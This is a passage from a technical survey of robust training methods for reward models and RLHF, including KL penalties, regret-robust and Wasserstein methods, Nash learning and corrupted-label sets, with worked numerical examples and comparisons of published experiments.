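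One can also start with a set of rewards and derive the penalty from it, as *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) does. Sets of different shapes can lead to the same penalty, so one cannot tell from the penalty alone which errors a developer had in mind.

### A poor reference model calls for the opposite setting

In the adversarial reading, a larger beta lets the opponent change the rewards more, so it protects better against a wrong reward. By contrast, Wu and colleagues recommend a smaller beta when the reference model is poor.

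The opponent looks for the worst reward for a given policy, while Wu and colleagues take the reward as given and look for the best policy within a KL radius of the reference model. Their formula for the best beta is

beta = square root of (variance of the reward under the reference model / (2 × radius)),

which is exact if those rewards follow a normal distribution. Quadrupling the radius halves beta.

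Their experiments support the advice within these limits. They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, and degraded the reference model by adding responses from the untuned GPT-2. When all the data were low quality, a beta of 0.01 did better than 0.1. In a second test on dialogue, the best beta fell as they added more rejected responses to the reference model's training data.

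The preference pairs stayed the same in the dialogue test, so the policy could safely rely on them. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels instead, lowering beta did not restore the performance of clean data, so they developed Dr. DPO, which reweights the pairs. Beta sets how far to trust the reward relative to the reference model. When both the labels and the reference model are bad, there is reason to trust each of them less, and no value of beta solves both problems.

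### Using disagreement between reward models

The KL penalty takes no account of how uncertain the reward model is about a particular response. A developer can estimate this by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat these scores as a distribution and apply a KL worst case to it. The result is an adjusted reward that replaces the original in RLHF:

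-beta × log( average of exp(-r/beta) ).

Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 1.6. The adjusted reward is 1.18 with beta at 1, and 0.16 with beta at 0.1. It approaches the lowest score as beta approaches zero and the mean as beta grows, so two common ways of combining reward models are special cases. A third, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, equals the adjusted reward when the scores follow a normal distribution, but in this example it gives about -2.0 with beta at 0.1, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

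Reversing both minus signs in the formula gives an optimistic version, which raises the reward of responses on which the models disagree. With beta at 1, the optimistic reward is 1.81. Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic version from a Bayesian argument and the pessimistic one from DRO, and they recommend the pessimistic version to guard against over-optimisation. For simplicity, they use the same beta here as in the KL penalty, but note that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal.

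The paper is theoretical, and the adjustment depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. Random labelling errors may produce such disagreement if each model learns from a different sample. But if most annotators share a bias, all ten models will probably learn it and agree, and the adjusted reward will be almost as wrong as the original.

### Worst-case reward or worst-case regret

These methods look for a policy whose reward is high in the worst case. Wang and colleagues argue instead for minimising the largest regret over all plausible reward functions. Regret is the reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy under the same reward function.

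The two responses in the earlier example have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.3, their true values in the worst case for reward are 0.7 and 0.6. The first response is still better, so the value-robust policy always chooses it. The uncertainty doesn't change the choice because the worst case lowers both rewards by the same amount.

Regret depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If the first response is overrated and the second underrated, their true rewards are 0.7 and 1.2, and a policy that always uses the first has a regret of 0.5. In the opposite case, the rewards are 1.3 and 0.6, and always using the second has a regret of 0.7. For a policy that uses the first response with probability p, the worst regret is the larger of 0.5 × p and 0.7 × (1 - p). It is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.7/1.2, or 58%, where the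 regret is 0.29.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a third criterion, which is to maximise a policy's smallest gain over a reference policy, here the policy from the previous round. If the reference policy uses each response half the time, any change from it could lower the reward, so the best choice is to keep the reference policy.

| Criterion | Share on first response | Estimated reward | Worst-case reward | Worst regret |
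|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Worst regret | 58% | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Worst gain over an even reference | 50% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The same hedging appears outside language models. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies how to assign treatments when hidden differences between patients make the effect uncertain. If the treatment might either help or harm, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret assigns it at random. If the sign of the effect is known, the policy is deterministic. Likewise, with errors of up to 0.3, the policy would always choose the first response once its estimated lead reached 0.6.

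Regret has an advantage over worst-case reward when an error affects every reasonable policy equally. If a reward model overrates all polite answers and every good policy is polite, the error lowers each good policy's worst-case reward but cancels out of comparisons between these policies.

But a developer who can put probabilities on the errors may not want to hedge. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, the first response is better on average, and always using it gives the lowest expected regret. The 58% policy makes sense for someone who knows only the limits on the errors and fears the worst combination. Even then, the policy limits only the average regret over random draws. If the second response is really 0.7 worse, each user who receives it loses the full 0.7.

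A KL penalty with a beta of 0.3 and a reference model that produces the two responses equally often would also put about 58% on the first response. But if the reference model produced the first response only 10% of the time, the KL policy would produce it 13% of the time, while the regret-robust policy would still produce it about 58% of the time.

### Wasserstein regret for language models

Wang and colleagues start with a population of users, each with a different reward function. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein set around the learned reward, and it contains distributions over reward functions instead of over comparisons. For the Wasserstein distance, they measure how far apart two reward functions are by the distance between their lists of rewards for the responses to a prompt.

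This set reduces to a set of mean rewards for each prompt, because a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward of each response. Wang and colleagues prove that a Wasserstein radius of delta allows exactly the mean rewards within a distance delta of the learned rewards. The method therefore protects the average user and not a minority. It treats a population split between people who love a response and people who hate it the same as one that is indifferent.

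Their algorithm limits the sum of the errors over all responses to a prompt, not the size of each error. With a total of 0.6, the regret-robust policy in the two-response example is again 58% and 42%. The value-robust policy changes from 100% to an even split, because the opponent would now put all the error on whichever response is more probable. Regret robustness hedges more than value robustness when each error is limited, but less when the sum is limited, so Wang and colleagues' finding that value robustness is too pessimistic depends on how one measures the errors.

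With more responses, the exact solution follows a "water-filling" rule. A threshold falls as delta grows, and every response whose estimated reward is above it gets a share of the probability. If a third response has an estimated reward of 0.5, it gets nothing until delta reaches 0.9. At 1.2, the three shares are 50%, 42% and 8%. As delta grows further, the policy approaches equal probability for every response. A language model that followed this literally would produce mostly gibberish, since nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish and the formula does not involve a reference model. In practice, the algorithm only adjusts responses that the current model has produced.

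It does so by changing the reward. Up to a constant, minimising the worst regret means maximising

E_pi[r] - maximum over responses y of: r(y) - delta × pi(y).

The gradient is the same as for ordinary reward maximisation with a bonus of delta for the response with the largest r(y) - delta × pi(y), meaning a response with a high score and too little probability. Searching all responses is impossible, so the algorithm samples 16 for each prompt and divides the bonus among them, giving larger shares to those with higher r(y) - delta × pi(y). It then passes the adjusted rewards to GRPO, a standard training algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The allowance delta grows in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, because the reward model's errors tend to grow as the policy drifts.

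Wang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using prompts from a public dataset of conversations. One reward model supplied the training reward and a larger one judged the results. The two agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. For each method, the table gives the highest improvement on the judging model, averaged over five runs, and the improvement in training reward at the same point. The two reward models use different scales.

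| Method | Improvement on judging model | Improvement in training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, shared bonus and growing allowance | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret-robust, bonus for one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Five reward models, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 |

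The best regret-robust version beat GRPO by 0.16, but the simpler version did worse than GRPO, so the gain depends on the shared bonus and the growing allowance. Wang and colleagues chose these settings from a grid using scores from the judging model, which also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to improve the training reward. The "truth" in the experiment is therefore another reward model that had already influenced the training, not human opinion. When the training reward agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed much more alike.

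A more serious gap is that every run, including the baselines, used a KL penalty of zero. The experiment shows that regret robustness can improve on unpenalised training, but not that it improves on training with a KL penalty, the safeguard most developers already use. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a KL penalty only limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward, whereas their method corrects the reward. The Donsker-Varadhan formula weakens that distinction because it shows that maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising a reward that an opponent has lowered.

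They also prove that their policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-robust one whenever the learned reward ranks all responses correctly. The theorem uses the limit on total error, and it applies to a case where neither form of hedging is needed, because always choosing the top-ranked response would do at least as well as either policy.

Regret may still be useful in related problems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) calls it a promising next step for cases where a developer is unsure how closely the learned reward correlates with the true one.

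### When no single reward fits the labels

All of these methods assume that some reward function describes what people want. Suppose that a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No annotator has made a mistake, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

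Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by working directly with the table of preference probabilities. Leaving aside a KL penalty on both sides, it looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any competitor. In the cyclic example, that policy uses each response a third of the time. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* treats the table as uncertain. An opponent chooses both the competitor and the table, as long as the KL divergences for the changed probabilities, summed over all pairs, stay within a radius rho.

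In this setting, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate also has the smallest worst-case regret, because the best win rate a policy can guarantee for any given table is exactly one half. For the earlier pair of responses, with the same limits of 0.3 on each reward and no KL penalty, this policy again puts about 58% probability on the first response and guarantees a win rate of 43%.

Solving the game exactly is generally intractable, so the method adds a multiplier that penalises the opponent for changing the table. The algorithm then updates the policy, its competitor, the table and the multiplier together. Under certain conditions, it provably gets close to the best worst-case win rate when each prompt has a fixed list of possible responses. The proof does not extend to a language model that writes freely.

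The first test used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. The preferences formed a cycle with one very small margin, of 1.5 to 4 percentage points, and two large ones. A slight change to the small margin breaks the cycle and makes one response the overall winner. When the training radius matched the test radius, the robust policy had a better worst case than ordinary Nash learning on all 60 prompts, by 0.016 to 0.049. But a robust policy trained for a radius of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary policy when the test radius was 0.1 or less.

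A divergence of 0.14 to 0.51 is enough to reduce the large margins to a tie, so the opponent could erase some of them at the larger radii, although the researchers describe them as out of its reach.

On a summarisation task, three language models compared summaries from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with the robust method against those from ordinary Nash learning. The robust version won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and 49% in the sixth. The judges had no part in training, so the result suggests some protection against a change of judge. It is weaker evidence about cyclic preferences, because only 1.4% of triples in the table used for training formed a cycle, and the closest Bradley-Terry model differed from the table by about 3 percentage points per pair.

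## Whether robust training is more than ordinary regularisation

The KL penalty in RLHF can be read as an opponent who lowers rewards. Conversely, training for the worst case over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, is often exactly or nearly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty. Sceptics conclude that a developer might as well pick a familiar penalty and tune its strength. Defenders reply that the ambiguity set determines which penalty to use and what its strength means.

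### Reweighting and the spread of the losses

The formula for the KL worst case minimises tau × rho + tau × log(average of exp(l_i/tau)) over the temperature tau. At high temperatures the second term is close to the mean loss plus variance/(2 × tau), where the variance is that of the losses across comparisons. The sum is then smallest at

tau = square root of (variance / (2 × rho)),

and putting this value back gives

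mean loss + square root of (2 × rho × variance).

The robust objective is therefore roughly the mean loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation, and the radius sets the multiple. The expression for tau has the same form as the formula for beta that Wu and colleagues take from earlier work by Louis Faury and others, except that it uses losses instead of rewards.

Blanchet and colleagues credit the general theorem to Henry Lam and to Duchi and Namkoong. It covers any divergence that is smooth around equal weights, as long as the losses are bounded. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the radius and the error is at most proportional to the radius itself, so the approximation improves as the set shrinks. For the four comparisons, it works well at small radii and then falls behind:

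| KL radius | Exact worst-case loss | Mean plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.095 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.387 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| 1.032 | 1.86 | 1.77 |

The formula is exact for a chi-squared set when the radius is small enough. The divergence here is half the mean squared relative change in weight. At a radius of 0.05, the worst weights on the four comparisons are 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.39, and the objective rises from 0.65 to 0.90. Each weight changes in proportion to the gap between that comparison's loss and the mean loss.

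Above a radius of about 1.01, this rule would require a negative weight. At a radius of 2, the formula gives the first comparison a weight of -0.10 and puts the objective at 2.22, although no loss in the data exceeds 2.0. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound in general.

If a developer added the standard deviation to the loss directly, with that multiple, the negative weight would train the model to do worse on a comparison it already gets right, because that narrows the spread of losses. The worst-case form never does this, since its weights cannot fall below zero. It also stays convex whenever the original loss is convex, while minimising the mean loss plus its variance can be computationally intractable even for convex losses. Kuhn and colleagues therefore present the worst case as a convex substitute for the variance penalty, and this advantage of DRO holds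 despite the equivalence.

### Moving the examples

When the reward is linear and the Wasserstein set keeps labels fixed, the norm penalty of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, rho × ||theta||*, is exact at every radius.

The penalty is exact only if the opponent can move features any distance. Suppose ||theta||* is 1 and the radius is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1. If the opponent moves only the fourth comparison, it can move it by 0.4, which raises the mean loss by 0.089. If it instead moves a thousandth of the data by 100, the mean loss rises by 0.0999. To get closer to 0.1, the opponent must move a still smaller share of the data further, to feature values that no real response has. If the set allows only realistic values, the norm penalty overstates the worst case.

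For other models, the penalty depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to each example. A small change to an example can raise its loss by up to about the distance moved times the length of that gradient. Rui Gao, Xi Chen and Anton Kleywegt proved that the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty, with a remainder that becomes negligible as the radius shrinks. Blanchet and colleagues sketch the reasoning. The form of the penalty depends on what the radius limits. The last column applies each form to the four comparisons, again with a linear reward and ||theta||* equal to 1.

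| What the radius limits | Penalty per unit of radius | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by each example | Average gradient length | 0.35 |
| Root mean square distance | Root mean square gradient length | 0.46 |
| Average distance, small moves only | Largest gradient length | 0.86 |
| Average distance, moves of any size | Norm of theta | 1.00 |

WDPO uses the second version. The choice of version is easy to overlook, but it can make the penalty almost three times as large for the same nominal radius.

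Deep networks weaken these results. A linear reward has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient can change over a short distance, so the approximation may hold only for a tiny radius. Finding the worst change to an example is also a non-convex problem. Algorithms usually take a few gradient steps and may not reach the worst case. If they don't, the loss they report is too low to serve as a guarantee.

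Text adds another difficulty because words do not change by small amounts. For a small radius, the exact penalty is the largest increase in loss per unit of distance over all possible edits. A gradient may estimate this badly. A developer can take gradients with respect to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but most nearby vectors correspond to no word. Inserting a "not" may also change which of two answers is better, but training with a set that keeps labels fixed treats the recorded preference as still correct.

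The variance result avoids these problems because it depends only on the losses, not on whether a linear formula or a large network produced them.

### Equal shrinkage on one question

On a single question, the robust methods are hard to tell apart from ordinary regularisation. In the example with 90 annotators who want long answers and 10 who want short ones, several methods lower the model's probability for the long answer from 0.90 towards 0.5, and each can reach any value in between with the right setting.

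The next table compares four methods, all tuned to give 0.805 on one question, and shows what the same settings give on a second question, where 60% of annotators prefer one answer. It assumes that the model can set each margin freely.

| Method | Setting | 90% question | 60% question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of the margin | 0.095 | 0.805 | 0.505 |
| Label smoothing | 0.119 | 0.805 | 0.576 |
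| Limited chance of reversal, l(m) + rho × max(m, 0) | 0.106 | 0.805 | 0.537 |
| Chi-squared set on each question's labels | 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.500 |

The methods now give different results, with label smoothing keeping most of the weaker preference and the chi-squared set treating it as a tie. Tuning the strength of one penalty therefore cannot reproduce all the others, and the developer has to decide how to divide the shrinkage between questions. An ambiguity set gives the developer a basis for this decision. If annotators reverse labels equally often on easy and hard questions, the set should reflect that. A set that widens near 50% makes more sense if close questions are more doubtful.

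A Wasserstein set does something similar for features. Suppose a developer thinks that the length of future answers will vary more than their other features. She can halve the distance assigned to changes in length, and the weight on length then counts double in the norm penalty. Blanchet and colleagues describe an investment model that sets these distances from market data, assigning smaller distances to changes in past returns when option prices imply high future volatility.

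A sceptic could still choose the same penalty without mentioning distributions. A Bayesian prior can also justify penalising some weights more than others. Here DRO adds one way to choose a penalty, and it is useful only if the developer can describe likely errors better than she can guess a good penalty.

### What the radius means

Defenders also argue that the radius is easier to interpret than a penalty coefficient. One way to set it is to require that the ambiguity set contain the true distribution with high probability, so that the robust objective is an upper bound on the true expected loss. For Wasserstein sets, this rule makes the radius shrink very slowly, as described earlier. For divergence sets, it fails when the data are continuous, because reweighting recorded examples cannot produce a continuous distribution.

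Blanchet and colleagues favour a less demanding rule called profile inference. The set must contain some distribution whose best-fitting parameters are the true ones, but it need not contain the true distribution itself. The developer picks the smallest radius for which this holds with, say, 95% probability.

With the chi-squared divergence defined above, that radius is about 1.92/n for one parameter and 10.5/n for 12. In the single-question example, 100 labels split 90 to 10 give a radius of 0.019, and the fitted probability falls from 0.90 to 0.841, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. With 10,000 labels and the same split, it falls only to 0.894. The rule gives the regularisation coefficient a clear meaning, because it moves the model to the most cautious preference that the sample does not rule out.

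In linear regression, robust training over a Wasserstein set with squared distances is exactly equivalent to the square-root LASSO, a standard method whose penalty can be chosen without knowing how noisy the data are. Profile inference suggests penalties similar to those statisticians had already derived for the square-root LASSO.

Profile inference does no more to address labelling errors than the coverage rule does, because its radius also shrinks as the dataset grows, while the errors remain.

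Most developers instead choose the radius by validation. They train with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This can select the wrong model when the held-out labels are noisy too. In the earlier example, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers A's share of the labels from 90% to 74%. On validation data with the same flips, a model that gives the correct probability of 0.90 has a log loss of 0.68, while one that gives 0.74 has a loss of 0.57 and one that gives 0.64 has a loss of 0.60. Validation would therefore favour even the model that gives 0.64 over the correct one, although 0.64 is further from the correct probability than the 0.74 that results from ignoring the noise.

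Counting correctly ranked pairs is safer if the flips are uniform. At a 20% flip rate, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% would score 68% and 65%, so the better one still scores higher, though it takes more data to confirm the difference. If the errors share a bias, choosing by accuracy on the noisy labels can also select the wrong model, and only carefully checked labels will help.

### No free improvement in large samples

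The sceptics' main theoretical result is a theorem in Lam (2021), *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*. It concerns the gap between the expected loss of a fitted model and that of the best possible model. Lam considers adjustments to ordinary training whose strength shrinks to zero, at any rate, as the data grow. The theorem shows that in large samples no such adjustment improves the distribution of this gap, so anyone who prefers smaller gaps and dislikes uncertainty about them would do at least as well with ordinary training.

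The proof multiplies the adjusted method's gap by n, so that it does not vanish, and splits it into three parts: the gap from ordinary training, a positive term that comes from bias, and extra noise that averages to zero. The adjustment can therefore only add to the gap from ordinary training.

In the single-question example, profile inference at the 95% level moves the fitted probability by 1.96 standard errors, whether there are 100 labels or 10,000. The bias shrinks only as fast as the random error, so the mean squared error is about 1 + 1.96², or 4.8, times that of ordinary training. Blanchet and colleagues accept that this is a valid criticism if accuracy in large samples is the only goal.

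Lam's theorem does not settle the dispute, however, because it also covers conventional penalties that fade with more data, and so gives no reason to prefer them to DRO. Nor does it rule out gains from DRO in small samples, where a model has many parameters to learn from few comparisons. The theorem also requires a smooth problem, and Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Duchi and Namkoong in which robust estimators learn faster than ordinary training for some losses that are not smooth.

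More importantly, the theorem assumes that the model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. A developer who expects a different population keeps the radius fixed and aims for the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss. Blanchet and colleagues report that the robust estimator then approaches those parameters at the usual n^(-1/2) rate, without the lasting bias. Ordinary training approaches different parameters, so comparing the two methods by their errors around the ordinary target would not test what robust training is meant to achieve.

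### When reweighting changes nothing

Another reason for scepticism applies even when the population changes. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, cite work by Weihua Hu and others showing that, for classification losses, robust training over a divergence set with no group structure reduces to ordinary training.

If a misranked pair has a loss of 1 and a correctly ranked pair has a loss of 0, the worst-case loss depends only on the error rate and rises with it. The most accurate model is therefore best under both the average and worst-case objectives. For example, with a KL set at a temperature of 1, a model that misranks 20% of pairs has a worst-case loss of 0.30, and one that misranks 30% has a worst-case loss of 0.42.

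Reward models train on the log loss, which also depends on confidence, so the two methods can still produce different models. But any gain in accuracy must come indirectly, from changing which comparisons a limited model fits. On the question with 90 and 10 annotators, for example, the KL worst case halves the margin but doesn't change the ranking.

Large networks may fit every comparison, and reweighting then has even less effect. Suppose a linear reward has more features than comparisons and is trained with a squared loss to give every recorded preference a margin of exactly 1. Whatever the weights, each training step adds multiples of the comparisons' feature differences to theta. If those differences are linearly independent, only one combination of them makes every margin 1. So if training starts at zero and fits every comparison, raising the fourth comparison's weight from 0.25 to 0.67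 changes how quickly the model fits it but not the final theta.

Runtian Zhai and others extend this argument in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM is ordinary training. They show that when a model has many more parameters than examples, a broad class of reweighting methods, including several forms of DRO, ends up close to the solution that ordinary training gives. Adding a regularisation penalty does not help if it is too weak to affect the fit to the training data. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that group DRO needed strong regularisation to protect the worst group.

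The argument assumes that training continues until the model fits every training example. But developers often make only a few passes over preference data, and weights can matter a good deal before the losses reach zero.

Hanselle and colleagues provide newer evidence from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the smallest of four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images. After 300 passes over the data, ordinary training classified 76.6% of the worst group correctly. Group DRO reached 79.7% with an exact formula for the weights and up to 81.4% with the running weights that Sagawa and colleagues used. A milder version of the formula reached 82.4%. Reweighting can therefore help a large network, at least when random cropping and flipping make the images harder to memorise.

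The exact formula did worse partly because it used small batches. About a fifth of them contained no examples from the smallest group, and the formula then concentrated on the worst group present. Giving the four groups equal, fixed weights achieved 80.6%, which is within the variation between runs of all the robust versions. Sagawa and colleagues had reached about 91% with settings tuned separately for each method. Careful tuning therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between group methods, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

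### One framework for several methods

Hanselle and colleagues describe robust training as a combination of three choices: a reference distribution, an ambiguity set around it, and whether to assume the worst or the best member of the set. DRO uses the recorded data as its reference and assumes the worst member. Label smoothing, Mixup and adding random noise to each example's features all alter the reference and have no set around it. Mixup does this by training on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Label relaxation assumes the best member, so it stops penalising a model once the model gives the recorded label a high enough probability.

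In linear regression with a squared loss, some regularisation methods duplicate one another. Random noise adds a penalty on the squared weights, known as ridge regression or weight decay. Label smoothing multiplies every weight by the same factor. Mixup changes nothing, so combining it with random noise gives only models that noise alone could produce at a different strength.

Noise and label smoothing have different effects. If the features vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, a ridge penalty might shrink the first weight by 9% and the second by 50%, whereas smoothing shrinks both equally. These results do not carry over to preference models, since Hanselle and colleagues give an example in which Mixup does change a model trained with the log loss.

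Their formula for Wasserstein DRO needs a correction because it uses the average gradient length, while their set limits the average distance that examples move. With a squared loss, an opponent could raise the expected loss without limit by moving a few examples very far. The formula fits a set that limits how far each example can move, which is how their training algorithm works.

In their preference experiment, they trained a small reward network on 30,331 helpfulness comparisons and tested it on harmlessness comparisons. The network scored fixed text features from an existing reward model. The table shows the share of harmlessness pairs that each method ranked wrongly. The first results column uses settings chosen on held-out helpfulness pairs, and the second uses settings chosen on half of the harmlessness pairs.

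| Method | Tuned on helpfulness | Tuned on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Random noise on features | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Mixup | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Label smoothing | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Label relaxation | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| KL reweighting | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Single method chosen by validation | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| Combination chosen by validation | 47.4% | 32.1% |

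Ordinary training did barely better than chance. Wasserstein DRO helped considerably, but random noise, the method closest to weight decay, helped slightly more. Ordinary training had no weight decay in this experiment, so the results do not show whether a tuned conventional penalty would have done as well as these methods.

On held-out helpfulness pairs, no method improved the log loss by more than 0.0001 at any strength, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. We would expect this from Lam's theorem, given a small network and plenty of data. It also explains why validation on familiar data led to such a poor choice of method, with an error of 48.0% when random noise could have achieved 38.8%.

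Tuning on harmlessness worked much better, but it used about 21,000 labelled pairs from the new task, and a developer with that many pairs could train on them directly.

KL reweighting, which could be set to the worst-case or the favourable form, had almost no effect. Hanselle and colleagues had restricted it to very mild settings because stronger ones did too much harm on helpfulness pairs. The weights were so even that a batch of 128 counted as more than 120 equally weighted examples. The result is therefore weak evidence about KLDPO or Dr. DPO, which may use far more uneven weights. The selected settings almost always used the worst-case form on images and more often used the favourable form on preferences, though only a handful were selected for preferences.

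Wasserstein DRO made a clearer difference in image recognition. With settings chosen on clean images, it reduced the error on corrupted images from 25.1% to 19.5%, though it raised the error by 6.2 percentage points on those with altered contrast and 2.6 points on foggy ones. Each pass over the data also took about 25 seconds instead of 7.

### A fair comparison

The experiments of Hanselle and colleagues come close to the comparison needed to settle the dispute. Every combination of methods was tried with the same number of settings, and the final scores came from data that was not used to choose those settings. But the weight decay was fixed throughout. The search over combinations also covered far more candidates in total than the search over single methods, about 1,500 against 200 on the preference data, although extra trials might not have helped a single method much because it has only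 one strength to tune.

Training time can also distort the result. In a preliminary test on images with a quarter of the labels wrong, Mixup beat ordinary training by 1.8 percentage points after 60 passes over the data and by 7.2 points after 180. When Hanselle and colleagues used validation to choose the length of each run, the advantage was 1.9 points, so most of the 7.2-point gain came from training the ordinary model for too long. They still used a fixed length in their main experiments because stopping early would have disadvantaged the more heavily regularised models.

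In a decisive test, researchers would tune weight decay, feature noise and stopping time for ordinary training, using as many trials and as much computing time as they give the robust method. They would tune both methods on the same validation labels and compute the final scores on carefully checked labels. They should report results for flipped labels and changed populations separately, since a method can improve one and worsen the other.

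A comparison of tuned weight decay with tuned DRO should also include a robust model whose radius is set by profile inference before anyone looks at validation data. If tuned weight decay matches tuned DRO, the sceptics are right that a developer loses nothing by using the simpler penalty. But if the preset radius does nearly as well as a tuned penalty, DRO would be useful even where the two methods produce identical models, because developers could skip tuning on noisy validation labels, which can mislead them.

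## Whether a worst-case method suits errors already in the data

Validation can help a developer decide how strong a robust method should be. It is less useful for choosing between the worst-case and favourable forms, because the validation labels usually contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Blanchet and colleagues base that choice on whether the problem arises before or after training, and justify this by comparing two games.

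They group small samples with later changes in the population because in both cases the developer commits to a model before finding out which distribution it will be used on. It is as if an opponent chose the distribution after seeing the model, so it makes sense to pick the model whose worst outcome is least bad.

When the errors are already in the data, the developer moves second rather than first. Moving second is never a disadvantage in this kind of game, so Blanchet and colleagues conclude that the developer can be somewhat optimistic about what the clean data looked like, which leads to the favourable form.

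The last step is the weakest, because a developer who sees the damaged data but not which parts are damaged might still prefer to be cautious. Blanchet and colleagues use the game to motivate the favourable form and support it with one theorem, about estimating an average from corrupted data. The theorem limits the search to "resilient" distributions, whose average barely changes if you remove a small share of the data. Within that limit, the favourable form achieves the smallest possible error, up to a constant. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for other problems.

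Preference data usually has both problems: some labels are wrong, and future users may have different preferences. Suppose that 90% of people prefer answer A but 10% of labels are flipped at random, so 82% of the labels favour A. Suppose also that support for A among future users could be up to ten percentage points lower. A developer who corrects for the flips before allowing for this change would aim for a probability of 0.80. One who applies the worst case directly to the recorded labels would aim for 0.72, because the flips have already lowered the share of labels favouring A.

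Okuno (2024), in *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression*, starts from a different point but also finds that optimistic and pessimistic methods address different problems. In his numerical experiments, optimistic methods reduce bias and pessimistic methods reduce variance. Collecting more labels does not remove bias from wrong labels, whereas variance is mainly a problem in small samples.

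### The smallest set that covers the truth

Chan and colleagues object to the optimistic half of this argument. They call the favourable form "antithetical to a robust formulation" and complain that its supporters justify it by its resemblance to older estimators instead of deriving it from a guarantee. The theorem about averages is a partial answer, but it requires resilience.

They start from the guarantee instead. They want a set of distributions that contains the clean one, even if somebody has corrupted a share alpha of the probability, and they require the chance of missing it to shrink exponentially as the data grow. Their set contains every distribution P for which there is some Q with

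total variation between P and Q of at most alpha, and KL(data, Q) of at most r.

Here Q is the corrupted distribution that generated the data. The total variation limit allows for the corruption, and the KL limit allows for the randomness of the sample. Chan and colleagues prove that any other method that gives the same guarantee and responds continuously to the data must produce a set at least as large. When outcomes are continuous, the set can fail to contain the truth, but enlarging it by any positive amount restores the guarantee. This problem doesn't affect the label on a fixed pair, which has only two possible values.

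With an alpha of 0.1 and a very large sample, the set for the question on which 82% of labels favour A runs from 0.72 to 0.92. With only 100 labels, and r chosen to match a standard 95% interval, it runs from 0.64 to 0.99. Both sets contain the true value of 0.90.

The developer still has to choose a member of the set. With the large sample, the worst-case form fits 0.72, the value closest to an even split, and the favourable form fits 0.92. The favourable form is nearer the truth here because uniform flips always move the share of labels favouring A towards 0.5. But if 72% of people really preferred A and an attacker had reversed enough labels to raise that share to 82%, the worst-case form would be exactly right. The set is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the likely direction of the errors.

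### Why the worst case can be infinite

The smallest set is still very large. It includes the recorded data with a share alpha replaced by copies of any single comparison, including one that nobody has ever made. The worst-case loss is therefore at least

(1 - alpha) × mean loss + alpha × largest possible loss.

The log loss has no maximum, because it grows almost linearly as the margin becomes more negative. The four comparisons in the running example have a mean loss of 0.65. With an alpha of 0.05, adding an invented comparison with a margin of -50 gives a bound of 3.12, and a margin of -1,000 raises the bound to about 51.

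If the reward is linear and the features can take any value, the worst-case loss is infinite for every set of weights except zero. A reward with zero weights has a loss of 0.69 on every possible comparison, so minimising the worst case would produce a model with no preferences. Limiting the margins avoids this. If they must stay between -5 and 5, the bound for the four comparisons is 0.87.

Chan and colleagues point out that the problem remains even without corruption, because their KL limit alone allows a share 1 - exp(-r) of the probability to be placed anywhere. KLDPO, the worst-case version of DPO with a KL set, avoids this problem by measuring the divergence in the other direction, so it can only reweight recorded comparisons. Its worst-case loss therefore never exceeds the largest recorded loss.

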